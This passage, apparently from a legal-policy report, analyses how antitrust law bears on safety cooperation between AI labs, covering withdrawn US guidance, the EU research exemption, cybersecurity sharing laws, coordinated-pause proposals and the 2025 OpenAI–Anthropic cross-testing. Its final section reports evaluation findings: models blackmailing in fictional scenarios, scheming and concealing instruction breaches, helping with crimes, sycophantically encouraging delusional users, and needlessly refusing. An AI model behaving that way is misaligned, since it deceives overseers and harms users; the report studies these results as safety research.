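
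DOJ withdrew its health-care statements on 3 February 2023, and the FTC followed on 14 July. The law firm ArentFox Schiff says that many companies and trade associations had relied on the statements' safe harbours when designing their data analytics. The 12-month limit in the RealPage settlement shows how much stricter DOJ later became in at least one industry.

The Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department wrote the broader *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) partly because a "perception that antitrust laws are skeptical" of agreements between competitors might deter useful projects. The agencies promised to apply the rule of reason even to an agreement that might otherwise be illegal per se, if the companies were genuinely combining their resources and reasonably needed the agreement to achieve the benefits. If an investigation found no potential for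 harm, the agencies would end it without asking the companies to prove any benefit.

Waste360's *A Cozy Competition* described the Guidelines' two safety zones. Under one, the agencies would not ordinarily challenge a collaboration if the participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market. This zone did not cover conduct that was illegal per se. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have held more than 20% of any market limited to frontier models, but perhaps not of a more broadly defined market.

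The other zone covered research and applied regardless of market share. The agencies would not ordinarily challenge a collaboration over its effect on research competition if at least three other independent efforts had the specialised assets and the incentive to do closely similar research. OpenAI and Anthropic might have qualified by citing Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If Google DeepMind had joined the collaboration, they would have needed another comparable lab outside it. The zone therefore favoured small partnerships, although a safety test is often more useful when every leading developer takes part.

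Even while in force, the Guidelines explicitly did not cover two questions that still matter to AI labs: how a collaboration might shut out competitors that did not join, and how joint standard-setting might harm competition. They would have offered little guidance on a complaint from a small developer that could not afford the labs' common safety test.

### The withdrawal of December 2024

The agencies withdrew the Guidelines on 11 December 2024 for several reasons (Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission, 2024). The courts had decided important cases since 2000, including *NCAA v. Alston*, and the Guidelines relied on policy statements that were no longer in effect. The agencies also objected that the Guidelines risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the antitrust statutes, and that their methods had not kept up with developments in technology and business strategy, such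 as AI and algorithmic pricing. They conceded that parts of the Guidelines might still describe the law accurately, but they offered no replacement and told businesses to consult the statutes and court decisions.

The FTC's five commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw the Guidelines. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to the timing because a new president would take office 40 days later. He agreed that the FTC should revisit its guidance from time to time, and he did not defend the Guidelines' content. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, raised the more practical objection that withdrawing the Guidelines without a replacement "leaves businesses grasping in the dark".

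The majority had good reasons to revise the 24-year-old Guidelines, but those reasons do not explain why the agencies withdrew them before they had a replacement. Labs lost a general account of how an investigation would proceed and a research safety zone that two of them might have used. They did not lose a defence in court, because the Guidelines had never bound judges or private plaintiffs.

Ferguson later became FTC chairman, and in February 2026 he said the withdrawal had affected millions of businesses, according to a comment from CCIA (2026), a technology trade association. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance the same month. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026) urged them to base the guidance on the NCRPA.

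### The European research exemption

The European Union still has a legally binding safe harbour for research. Regulation 2023/1066, which took effect on 1 July 2023, exempts qualifying research agreements from the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements. Its definition of research includes the technical testing of products. Companies decide for themselves whether they qualify and do not have to notify anyone.

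Competitors qualify only if their combined share is no more than 25% of the relevant product and technology markets when they sign. They must also give each other full access to the final results for further research and use. The whole agreement loses its exemption if it includes a "hardcore" restriction, such as a limit on output, though there are exceptions for joint production. The parties must stay free to do independent research in unrelated fields, and in the same field once the project ends. The European Commission or a national authority can withdraw the exemption from an agreement that turns out to harm competition.

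The European exemption gives a qualifying lab more protection than the NCRPA does, because it makes the lab's agreement lawful, while the NCRPA mostly reduces what a lab would pay if it lost an antitrust suit. But the market leaders may be too large to qualify for the European exemption, whereas the NCRPA has no size limit. Both laws protect joint research but not agreements that limit what each company sells.

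### Asking an agency first

Companies with a specific plan can ask DOJ for an opinion before they start, and DOJ answers in a business review letter. The request must be in writing and concern proposed conduct, so labs cannot use the procedure to get approval for a test they have already run. DOJ publishes the request with its answer and normally releases the supporting documents 30 days later, unless the company shows good cause to keep them confidential. A lab would need to make that case carefully if the documents described an unreleased model.

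The FTC's equivalent is an advisory opinion. The commissioners can issue one if the question is either substantial and new or of significant public interest, and staff can answer other requests. The FTC will not normally answer hypothetical questions or questions about conduct it is already investigating. It can also decline if a proper answer would need an extensive investigation, as a question about a technical AI project may well do.

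An FTC opinion from the commissioners gives more protection than one from staff. The FTC can later withdraw a commissioners' opinion, but it will not act against a company for relying on it in good faith, provided the company disclosed the relevant facts and stops the conduct promptly when told. After a staff opinion, the commissioners remain free to bring a case. As with a DOJ letter, customers and states can still sue.

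DOJ's reviews can take too long for labs that release new models every few months. In the early 1990s DOJ set itself a target of 60 to 90 days for reviewing joint ventures and information exchanges, but complicated requests have taken longer. IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, waited about four months, from late September 2014 to early February 2015, for an answer about a new patent policy. Avanci, which licenses wireless patents from many owners together, waited about eight months for its letter of July 2020. IEEE and Avanci could wait because the patents involved would still be in force, but an AI lab might be testing a different model by the time DOJ answered.

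The agencies showed in 2020 that they could move much faster. On 24 March, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they promised to answer requests related to public health within seven days of receiving all the information they needed. Eleven days later, DOJ cleared a plan by McKesson and four other distributors to work with the government on supplying protective equipment and medicines.

A second letter, in July 2020, is a closer precedent for AI labs. DOJ told Eli Lilly and five other drug companies that it did not intend to challenge their plan to share limited information about manufacturing antibody treatments for COVID-19. The treatments were still in development, and the companies wanted to expand production quickly if any of them worked. They agreed not to exchange information about prices. The letter shows that DOJ could accept technical cooperation on unreleased products. But the plan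 served a clear public-health goal by increasing output during an emergency, and labs asking to delay a release would be requesting almost the opposite.

### Cybersecurity information

Congress and the agencies have gone furthest in protecting collaboration on cybersecurity. The same hackers can attack competing companies, and one company's warning may let another fix the vulnerability in time. In 2000 DOJ approved a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, an energy research body, to exchange such information. The agencies relied on DOJ's analysis of that plan in their joint policy statement of 10 April 2014.

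The agencies concluded that "properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns". They stressed that the information is valuable for security and very technical. It might be malware's digital signature or a method of blocking the malware, neither of which would normally help a company predict a competitor's prices. In December 2024, the agencies said that their withdrawal of the 2000 Guidelines did not affect this statement.

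Congress added a true antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or help each other prevent or respond to a cybersecurity threat. An indicator can describe a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. The Act also has other protections for sharing information, such as confidentiality for what companies give the government.

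Despite the exemption, the Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". The last item would make it risky for two labs to discuss an unreleased model, even if their meeting began with a genuine security problem.

Some AI safety information fits the Act fairly well. If one lab discovers that attackers are using a particular series of prompts to make models write malware or reveal stored data, it would have a good argument that warning another lab counts as sharing a threat indicator. Felstead sees some merit in applying the existing wording to research shared between frontier labs, but he would prefer an express AI provision. His caution is reasonable, because a test of whether a model lies to its supervisor, or gives useful advice about pathogens, may reveal a serious danger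 without revealing any threat to a computer system.

The Mondaq note similarly describes the 2014 statement as a useful model for sharing vulnerabilities, but one that does not necessarily settle questions about the pace of development, model capabilities or release timing. A joint evaluation report may contain both types of information, so labs would be safer if they separated urgent warnings from details of a competitor's product plans.

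### An exemption with an expiry date

The 2015 Act was due to last ten years, and Congress has struggled to renew it. It expired at the end of September 2025. A spending law restored it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). It then lapsed again for a few days. A renewal signed on 3 February extended it until 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

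Congress then extended the Act again, through 11 December 2026. The Senate approved a stopgap funding bill that included the extension by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* (2026). President Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* (2026).

Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, as the obstacle to a longer renewal that otherwise has bipartisan support. He wants any such renewal to address concerns about free speech. Industry groups replied that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse where companies and agencies find and repair software vulnerabilities, while AI systems are making those vulnerabilities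 easier to exploit.

Section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill would extend the Act for longer, through 2035, and add a definition of AI, MeriTalk (2026) reported. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep the provision in the final bill, but the Senate had not yet begun debating its own version.

In early December, lawmakers were negotiating a temporary funding package that would last until late March and might include the defence bill, according to The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action*. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that the Senate majority leader took a procedural step towards such a package on 3 December, but that the parties were still arguing about military action against Iran. As of that date, Congress had not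 extended the 2015 Act beyond 11 December.

If it lapses, labs can still share vulnerability reports under the 2014 statement and ordinary antitrust law. Congress might make a later renewal retroactive, as it did in February 2026, but a lab's lawyers could not promise that to an engineer deciding whether to send a warning that day.

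## The first analyses of AI safety cooperation, 2019 to 2024

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter in which it promised to help a competitor under certain conditions. A year later, three of its researchers explained why competing developers might have to cooperate to build AI safely. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) is mainly about incentives and has only a few sentences on antitrust law. Lawyers then had to work out how much of the recommended cooperation was legal.

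### Safety as a collective action problem

Companies in most industries have financial reasons to sell safe products. Customers pay more for them, and a dangerous product can bring lawsuits and fines. Askell and colleagues thought these incentives were weaker in AI because customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and because many victims of an accident might not be customers. Competition could weaken the incentives further if being first to market is valuable. When one developer cuts its testing to move faster, the others cut theirs to keep up. They all end up in roughly the same competitive position as before, but with more dangerous systems.

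The researchers described this as a game in which two companies each choose whether to develop AI responsibly. The payoffs below, invented for illustration, show how well one company does in each case. Higher numbers are better.

| | Other lab is careful | Other lab is careless |
|---|---|---|
| This lab is careful | 10 | 0 |
| This lab is careless | 7 | 4 |

If this lab thinks there is a probability *p* that the other will be careful, being careful is worth 10*p* on average, and being careless is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 3*p*. Being careful is better only if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. If each lab puts the chance at 50%, both will be careless and get 4 each, although each would have got 10 if both had been careful. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each company expects to do better by not cooperating.

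Better information can solve the problem. If, after a joint test, each lab believes the other is 60% likely to be careful, both will be careful. A penalty can also solve it. If a lab loses 3 points for being careless while the other is careful, its payoff in that case falls from 7 to 4, and the threshold drops from 57% to 40%.

The researchers did not claim that AI companies were certainly in this position. They pointed out that late entrants to a market sometimes do better than pioneers, and that real companies make many decisions over several years rather than a single choice to be careful or careless.

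They also saw why antitrust law might get in the way. A price war is a collective action problem too, since the sellers would all earn more if none cut prices. But customers benefit from the war, and antitrust law forbids sellers to agree to end it. Pollution is different because the public suffers when companies compete by neglecting to control it. Askell and colleagues put a race to cut safety spending in the same group. The distinction makes economic sense, but a lab could not expect a judge to accept it, because the Supreme Court had refused in 1978 to let the engineers argue that competition was dangerous in their profession.

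They added that companies can cooperate on safety without giving up competition in research. Labs could all maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety and still race to build the best model. An agreement on a minimum is easier to defend than the agreement for which BMW and Volkswagen were fined, because any lab can do more than the minimum. It could still raise costs for every participant, and a court might ask whether the labs passed those costs on to customers.

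In their most direct advice on antitrust, they suggested that companies do joint research on benchmarks, safety datasets and ways to verify what an AI system can do, provided the work was procompetitive and lawful. They cited the agencies' 2000 Guidelines, which were still in force. They expected the research to give companies, among other benefits, a clearer idea of who was working on what. That might reduce the fear that drives a race, but a plaintiff could describe it as learning a competitor's research plans.

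In a footnote, they mentioned forthcoming work by Cullen O'Keefe on self-regulation that would comply with antitrust law. The Institute for Law & AI lists a September 2021 article by him on that subject.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a competitor

Askell and colleagues cited the promise in OpenAI's charter to assist a safety-conscious competitor as an example of a company trying to avoid a dangerous race. The promise would typically apply if the competitor had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" in building artificial general intelligence. It would become an agreement once the competitor accepted OpenAI's help. Felstead objects that the charter does not define a safety-conscious project or explain how anyone would measure its chance of success. Without such criteria, the legal risk is hard to assess until OpenAI negotiates a deal.

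Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, analysed the promise much more closely in a review of fourteen forms of cooperation. These ranged from exchanges of information to a "windfall clause", under which a company would give up part of any extraordinary profits from AI. Shin-Shin Hua was a competition lawyer, and Haydn Belfield worked on AI policy and had co-written a 2020 report with Miles Brundage and others on how developers could support their claims about AI with evidence. Hua and Belfield studied EU law, but they expected arrangements that caused problems there to cause similar problems in the United States. They thought careful design could keep these forms of cooperation from raising serious concerns.

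OpenAI's promise needed particular care because, under EU law, companies can break antitrust rules by reaching a common understanding, even if they never act on it. A company that publishes a promise on its own has not made an agreement, but if its competitors respond with matching promises, a regulator may infer that they have reached an understanding in public. In a case about container shipping, the European Commission had taken the preliminary view that carriers might break the law by announcing future price increases, although it had no evidence of direct contact between them.

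Hua and Belfield therefore advised OpenAI not to ask other companies to make the same promise. This is sound legal advice, but it makes the promise less useful. A promise to drop out of a race does more good if several leading companies make it, and OpenAI would have to hope that the others did so without being asked.

Carrying out the promise could create a separate violation. OpenAI might merge with the leading developer or work on its project, and either would involve an agreement. If OpenAI instead decided alone to slow its own research or move staff from products to safety, EU law would not treat that as an agreement. Hua and Belfield preferred arrangements that kept the assisting company in AI development and left enough other competitors in the market.

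They also recommended starting any cooperation early. Under the European guidelines they used, joint research is most worrying when both companies could have developed the product alone, when they begin working together shortly before launch, and when few credible competitors remain. OpenAI's typical trigger comes close to that situation, because it would apply only when another developer was likely to succeed within two years. OpenAI would face much the same difficulty under Section 1, where a plaintiff could argue that it had withdrawn just as competition mattered most.

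The result in Europe could also depend on whether advanced AI counts as a new product. The research exemption then in force protected joint work on an entirely new product throughout the research and for seven years after the first sale, as long as the companies did not limit output or eliminate competition in innovation. If the technology only improved on existing products, the companies needed a combined market share of 25% or less, so a leading lab might not qualify.

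Companies that do not qualify for the exemption can still defend an agreement by proving that it brings real benefits, that consumers share in them, that the restrictions are necessary, and that enough competition remains. Hua and Belfield expected safety improvements to count as benefits, which a regulator could weigh against higher prices or lower output. They compared this defence with the American rule of reason. But an American court that applied the per se rule to an output limit would not weigh the benefits at all, so the choice of rule matters more in the United States.

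They warned labs that a competitor that had fallen behind might report the leaders to slow them down. It could have useful evidence if it had attended early discussions about cooperating. In the United States, it might also sue for triple damages itself.

### A request for guidance and a new forum

In June 2023, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination antitrust law allowed. It made the request in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency that had asked how to hold AI developers accountable. Anthropic thought that sensible coordination on "consumer-friendly standards" was possible but said guidance would be welcome. It repeated the request in *Charting a path to AI accountability*, a post published the same week. Felstead dates the comment to 2024, but Anthropic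 submitted it a year earlier, before the main industry commitments on sharing safety information.

Other parts of the comment show why labs would want clearer rules as testing became more thorough. Anthropic argued that auditors need more than a customer's API account, because they must be able to fine-tune a model (train it further on examples of a particular task) to find out what it can really do. Anthropic was building a way for an independent evaluator, the Alignment Research Center, to do this without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. It also recognised that developers would worry more about confidentiality if competitors could read an audit, and proposed publishing only the high-level findings as one solution.

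Anthropic also suggested that developers confidentially tell their governments about large training runs, including expected completion dates, before starting them. Competitors who exchanged those dates directly would take an obvious antitrust risk. If the information goes only to a government that keeps it secret, officials can prepare for a dangerous model without helping another lab adjust its plans in response.

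Two announcements in July 2023 encouraged more contact between labs. On 21 July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to share information with one another and with governments about managing AI risks, and to join a forum for developing common safety practices. On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta later joined, and the Forum set up a fund for independent safety research.

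The White House could encourage the companies to share information, but it could not give them an antitrust exemption without an act of Congress. The commitments were still fairly safe because they mostly concerned risks and testing, and did not require the companies to delay products together. The Forum gave the companies a place to discuss common practices without arranging each contact separately. But meetings at an industry body receive no special protection, so members would have to keep launch plans out of the discussion, as in a direct call. Felstead found few public details of how the Forum's later information-sharing arrangement worked, so it is difficult to judge how well members kept those plans out.

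### The coordinated pause

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a much more ambitious kind of cooperation, in which one model's test result could stop work at several companies. Felstead's summary of their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, and holds back related research.
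3. Other developers learn of the failure and apply the same pause to their own similar models and research.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability, and the developers put suitable safeguards in place.
5. Each developer resumes work only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

Most of the legal risk comes from step 3. Suppose Lab A discovers that its new model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, and stops work on it. Lab A made that decision independently, so the decision does not break Section 1. Lab B then withdraws a similar model that has not failed any test. If Lab B had promised to do so, its customers lose a product because of an agreement between two competitors. The pause on publishing also limits competition in research, because other developers cannot build on unpublished work.

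Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. Output can fall in all of them, but Section 1 applies only if the labs have agreed to let it fall. The table gives Felstead's analysis of each version.

| Version | What causes a lab to pause | Is there an agreement between labs? | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, perhaps under public pressure | No | Low |
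| Pausing agreement | A contract with other labs | Yes | High, and a court might apply the per se rule |
| Mutual auditor | A contract with an auditor that tests several labs | A court might infer one from the matching contracts | Substantial, but with a better argument for the rule of reason |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | No | Little or none for what the law requires |

Voluntary pausing is the safest version that labs could adopt without a new law. Even if every lab stopped, a plaintiff would still need evidence of an agreement. The notices in step 3 could weaken this defence. If labs repeatedly sent each other private warnings and then paused within days, a plaintiff could argue that they had a tacit understanding. Publishing the warnings would help, since each lab would then be reacting to public information.

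The drawback is that labs may keep going. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead's explanation is that labs had no assurance their competitors would stop too. The labs' failure to pause is weak evidence for this, since some may have thought a pause unnecessary even if everyone joined.

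A pausing agreement gives labs that assurance, but it also gives a plaintiff most of what is needed to prove an antitrust violation. Under Alaga and Schuett's proposal, the labs would sign a contract to commission outside tests, report failures to one another and pause specified work. The contract would prove that the labs had an agreement, and its terms would show the restraint. If the court classified the pause as a naked output restriction, the plaintiff would not have to show that it was unreasonable.

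In the mutual auditor version, each lab signs its own contract with an independent organisation, agreeing to pause if one of its models fails or if the auditor reports that another lab's model has failed. Felstead thinks this version is easier to defend, particularly if the auditor uses objective tests and has no discretion over when to order a pause. He compares it to college football, where the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to an output limit.

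The comparison with college sports is limited because colleges cannot stage a game without agreeing on rules, while labs already develop and sell models without a joint pause. The labs would have to persuade a court that customers were buying something the labs could not provide separately, such as assurance that no leading model had an unresolved danger. A court might instead see a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which the labs coordinated through the auditor. If every lab signed knowing that its competitors had accepted the same terms, the matching contracts could help prove that the labs had agreed with one another.

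The labs could reduce the risk if each promised the auditor only that it would pause its own failed models. One lab's result would then not affect another lab's output. But this would remove step 3, and a lab that paused would again do so while its competitors continued.

Felstead also raises the possibility of treating the auditor as a standards body under the NCRPA. This would probably help the auditor more than the labs, since the Act's protections for standards bodies do not cover participating companies.

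A law requiring labs to pause would be the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem, because labs that obey the same law have not conspired with each other. The law would protect them only for the pause it required. If it required three months and the labs privately agreed to wait six, the additional three months would expose them to the same claims as any other agreement to pause.

### Evidence that the pause is binding

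In 2026 Felstead identified a more basic problem with any private pause. A lab will hesitate to pause unless it can check that its competitors have paused and expects them to face consequences if they cheat. But ways of checking compliance and punishing cheating also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

The earlier game shows why labs would want inspections and penalties. With the same payoffs, a lab that sees a 50% chance of its competitor pausing will keep working. Pausing becomes worthwhile if inspections raise that estimate to 60%, or if a penalty lowers the threshold for pausing to 40%. But the inspection reports would show that each lab knew what the others were doing, and the penalty clause would show that none of them was free to resume work. It helped the Las Vegas hotels in court that they could ignore their software's recommendations, but a lab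 facing a penalty for resuming work could not make the same argument.

Detailed rules can also help the defence, but only if the court applies the rule of reason. A published trigger and a clear end point make it harder for labs to prolong a pause for profit, and an independent auditor can show that the model did fail. Under the per se rule, the labs could not use this evidence, but the plaintiff could still use the contract against them. The proposals of September 2026 to pace frontier development faced the same difficulty wherever they relied on commitments between labs.

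Askell and colleagues had mentioned nuclear power as an industry where a government regulator helped solve the enforcement problem. US nuclear operators run a body that inspects power plants and spreads good practice. Observers generally consider it more successful than a similar programme in the chemical industry, possibly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions. If a regulator enforced an AI pause required by law, the labs would not have to punish each other.

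### Whether legal caution was stopping cooperation

Hua and Belfield, Anthropic, and Felstead all worried that legal uncertainty would discourage useful work. Felstead gave the example of a lab's general counsel, who might advise against a pause even if the company had a good chance of winning in court. A cautious lawyer might apply the same reasoning to smaller projects, because the company would pay for the lawsuit while much of the safety benefit would go to the public.

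The argument that antitrust law could deter safety cooperation was stronger than the evidence that it was already doing so. Anthropic's 2023 request shows that one lab found the law unclear, but Anthropic did not say that lawyers had stopped a particular project. Askell and colleagues gave several reasons why AI companies rarely did joint research, including the difficulty of separating research from product plans, security concerns and the problems of working across languages and long distances. They did not list antitrust law as a reason, although they discussed it in the same part of their paper.

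Felstead wrote in November 2025 that no frontier lab had asked DOJ for a business review letter about a safety collaboration. He suggests that labs may fear DOJ would refuse to answer, which could leave them less certain than before and worried about an investigation. That is plausible, but labs may also have made no requests because they had few joint projects they wanted to pursue.

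## The 2025 cross-testing of released models by OpenAI and Anthropic

On 27 August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the results of safety tests they had run on the other's models. OpenAI called it the first major exercise of its kind between labs. Earlier legal analysis had mostly dealt with proposals, but these two competitors had tested each other's products, and both described their methods in detail.

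### The models and the access

In June and early July, Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which it chose as a representative sample of OpenAI's most widely used models, according to Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already public. OpenAI launched its next flagship, GPT-5, in early August, after the testing period but before the two reports appeared. Anthropic left out o3-pro, which was already on the market, because its testing software did not work well with that model's interface.

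Each lab tested the other's models through the public API, but both companies relaxed some of the safety filters that operate outside the model. OpenAI (2025) described this as common practice in tests for dangerous capabilities, because the filters would otherwise interfere. Ordinary customers have to use a model with its filters on, so each lab had somewhat more access than it could have bought. Neither company reported receiving the other's weights or training methods. Anthropic could not run tests that depend on a model's private reasoning, the text some models write before they answer, but OpenAI published several passages of Claude's reasoning.

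The labs exchanged their results before publication. Anthropic said they did this to reduce the chance of a major misunderstanding about how either side had used the other's models.

### What the tests found

Anthropic tested what a model would try to do in a difficult situation, such as when a user asks for help with a crime. Its main tool was an automated auditor, built from a version of Claude, that played the user and invented the setting. Another Claude model then scored the conversations. For the misuse scores, Anthropic used about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

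OpenAI mostly reused tests it had designed for its own models. Some used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into breaking its rules. Others tested for scheming, where a model secretly works against its instructions or lies about what it has done. OpenAI had designed the scheming tests with Apollo Research, an independent evaluator.

| Tester | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
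| Anthropic | Help with crimes and violence | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help, usually after a simple request; o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Anthropic | Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | About 4% of conversations for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic | Blackmail in a fictional scenario | 9% of runs for o3, 1% for o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Perfect scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 |
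| OpenAI | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised forms | Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but grading errors explained most of the gap |
| OpenAI | Factual questions without web access | Claude refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but made more errors |
| OpenAI | Scheming in 13 simulated tasks, with 100 runs of each | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; the two companies' models differed little overall |

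Anthropic also saw some sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in every model and considered it a problem in all but o3. In some conversations, models from both companies eventually encouraged users who seemed to be delusional. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, an unusual finding for a company to publish about a competitor.

Both labs warned against using the results to rank the models precisely. Anthropic had built much of its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the unfamiliar tool format in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming tests against its own smaller reasoning models. A lab would therefore have had trouble telling from the scores how far ahead or behind it was, which made the scores less useful as commercial intelligence.

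### What a customer could not have learned

The relaxed filters gave each lab its clearest advantage over a customer. If a customer asks ChatGPT how to weaponise anthrax and gets a refusal, the refusal may have come from the model or from a filter. Anthropic could observe more of the model's own behaviour, and in one test GPT-4.1 explained the process. A competitor could use such results to judge how much OpenAI relied on its filters, but Anthropic published them, and by then OpenAI had launched a newer model.

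Each lab also learned how the other looks for faults. OpenAI said Anthropic's tests covered areas that OpenAI did not prioritise, including whistleblowing, where a model reports its operator to outsiders. But Anthropic had already described that behaviour in the safety report for Claude 4, and it was publicly releasing several of its tests. OpenAI was already publishing its models' results on some of the tests it ran on Claude.

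Customers got the main findings when the reports came out, so the labs' early access was temporary. A plaintiff would probably be more interested in what the researchers said to each other during the testing, which ended about a month before GPT-5 came out. If an Anthropic researcher had asked whether to wait for the next model and someone at OpenAI had replied with a launch date, that message would have been more competitively sensitive than all the published scores. Neither company reported any discussion of launch dates, prices or product plans, but they would be unlikely to mention one in a public report.

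### The exercise under the rule of reason

Felstead thinks this kind of testing is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. The facts of the 2025 exercise support his view, although some parts of the labs' defence would be stronger than others.

Anthropic said the labs had "agreed to evaluate each other's public models", but that agreement does not appear to restrain competition. Neither company reported promising anything about prices, customers or releases, and their later conduct does not suggest that they did. OpenAI launched GPT-5 after the tests without waiting for the joint publication, and Anthropic also updated its models during the summer.

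A plaintiff would probably define the market narrowly, as frontier models, so that the two labs held a large share of it. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) called them two of the biggest rivals in the industry. The labs could respond by citing Goldstein and Salib (2026), two academics who argue in the *Minnesota Law Review*'s online supplement that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but that a competitor can match it cheaply six months later, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with GPT-4o. If so, two leading labs could not keep prices high for long. But six months is a long time for a customer who needs the best model now, so the labs would be unwise to rely on this argument for their defence.

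The plaintiff would then have to show harm, and the most plausible theory is that the exercise weakened competition on safety. A lab that learns its rival is no safer might spend less on improvements. Publishing the results makes this less likely, because customers can see the same faults and demand better. The labs' later results don't suggest that they reduced their safety efforts. Anthropic measured significant progress on misuse in its next model, Opus 4.1, and OpenAI reported substantial improvements in GPT-5.

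Another theory is that two companies could use the exchange of results before publication to tone down each other's bad news. Customers would then get less information, as the insurers did when the dentists withheld X-rays. The published reports make this hard to believe. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's models had helped with bomb recipes and plans for terrorist attacks, and OpenAI printed passages in which Claude planned how to avoid admitting that it had breached its instructions. Both companies removed dangerous details, but readers could still see that the models had failed.

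If the case reached the question of benefits, the labs would have little evidence that either had fixed a fault because the other found it. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, and it credited part of GPT-5's improvement on misuse to its own new training technique. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its models but did not attribute any particular fix to OpenAI's tests. The labs could more easily show that the public benefited, since customers received two detailed comparisons of products they could buy, each written by a company with a reason to look for a competitor's faults.

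The plaintiff's last argument would be that the labs could have got the same benefits without dealing with each other directly. An independent evaluator could have tested both companies' models, or each lab could have released its tests openly. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that open release could be "a more scalable path" than close coordination between developers. Anthropic later released Petri, an automated auditing tool that anyone, including a competitor, can run on a model without making an agreement with Anthropic.

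The labs could reply that publishing tests does not give outsiders access to a model with relaxed filters, and that a rival's researchers bring experience that few evaluators have. The labs had also shared little beyond ordinary API access. Under *Alston*, they would not have to prove that they had chosen the least restrictive means. A court would probably not reach this question, because the plaintiff would struggle to prove harm. Whatever the benefits of the exercise, the legal risk was low mainly because the labs had restrained competition so little.

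### Why the labs tested only released models

In November 2025 Felstead called the exercise's limit to public models a "potential shortfall", but did not say what had caused it. In March 2026 he suggested that antitrust fear might have been the reason, but offered no evidence. The International Center for Law & Economics later repeated the suggestion in a regulatory comment, but it cited his article and so adds no independent support.

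Neither company's report mentioned antitrust or directly explained why it left out unreleased models. Anthropic said only that GPT-5 had not been available. It expected such exercises to remain a small part of its safety work because they take a lot of organising and often require expertise in unfamiliar models. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run, though it thought common testing software would make them easier.

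The best evidence for the antitrust explanation comes from Just Security, an online law and policy journal. It reported in 2026 that employees of some leading developers, speaking off the record, often named their in-house lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for the lack of collaboration. This evidence is stronger than anything available when Felstead wrote his first paper, because it comes from people inside the companies. But the employees were anonymous, and they were describing collaboration in general, not the 2025 exercise. The lawyers at OpenAI and Anthropic evidently did not block that exercise. They may have approved it on condition that it covered only released models, but nobody has said so publicly.

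Trade secrets provide a simpler explanation, since an unreleased model is among the most valuable things a lab owns. In October 2026 a Reuters report, carried in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, said OpenAI and Anthropic worried that independent evaluators working inside their offices might take proprietary information to rivals. The labs discussed having staff watch the evaluators, and stopping an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. A lab that considers such precautions with an independent evaluator has even more reason to keep an unreleased model from a rival. The report concerns a different kind of access, more than a year after the exercise, but the labs had the same commercial reasons for secrecy in 2025.

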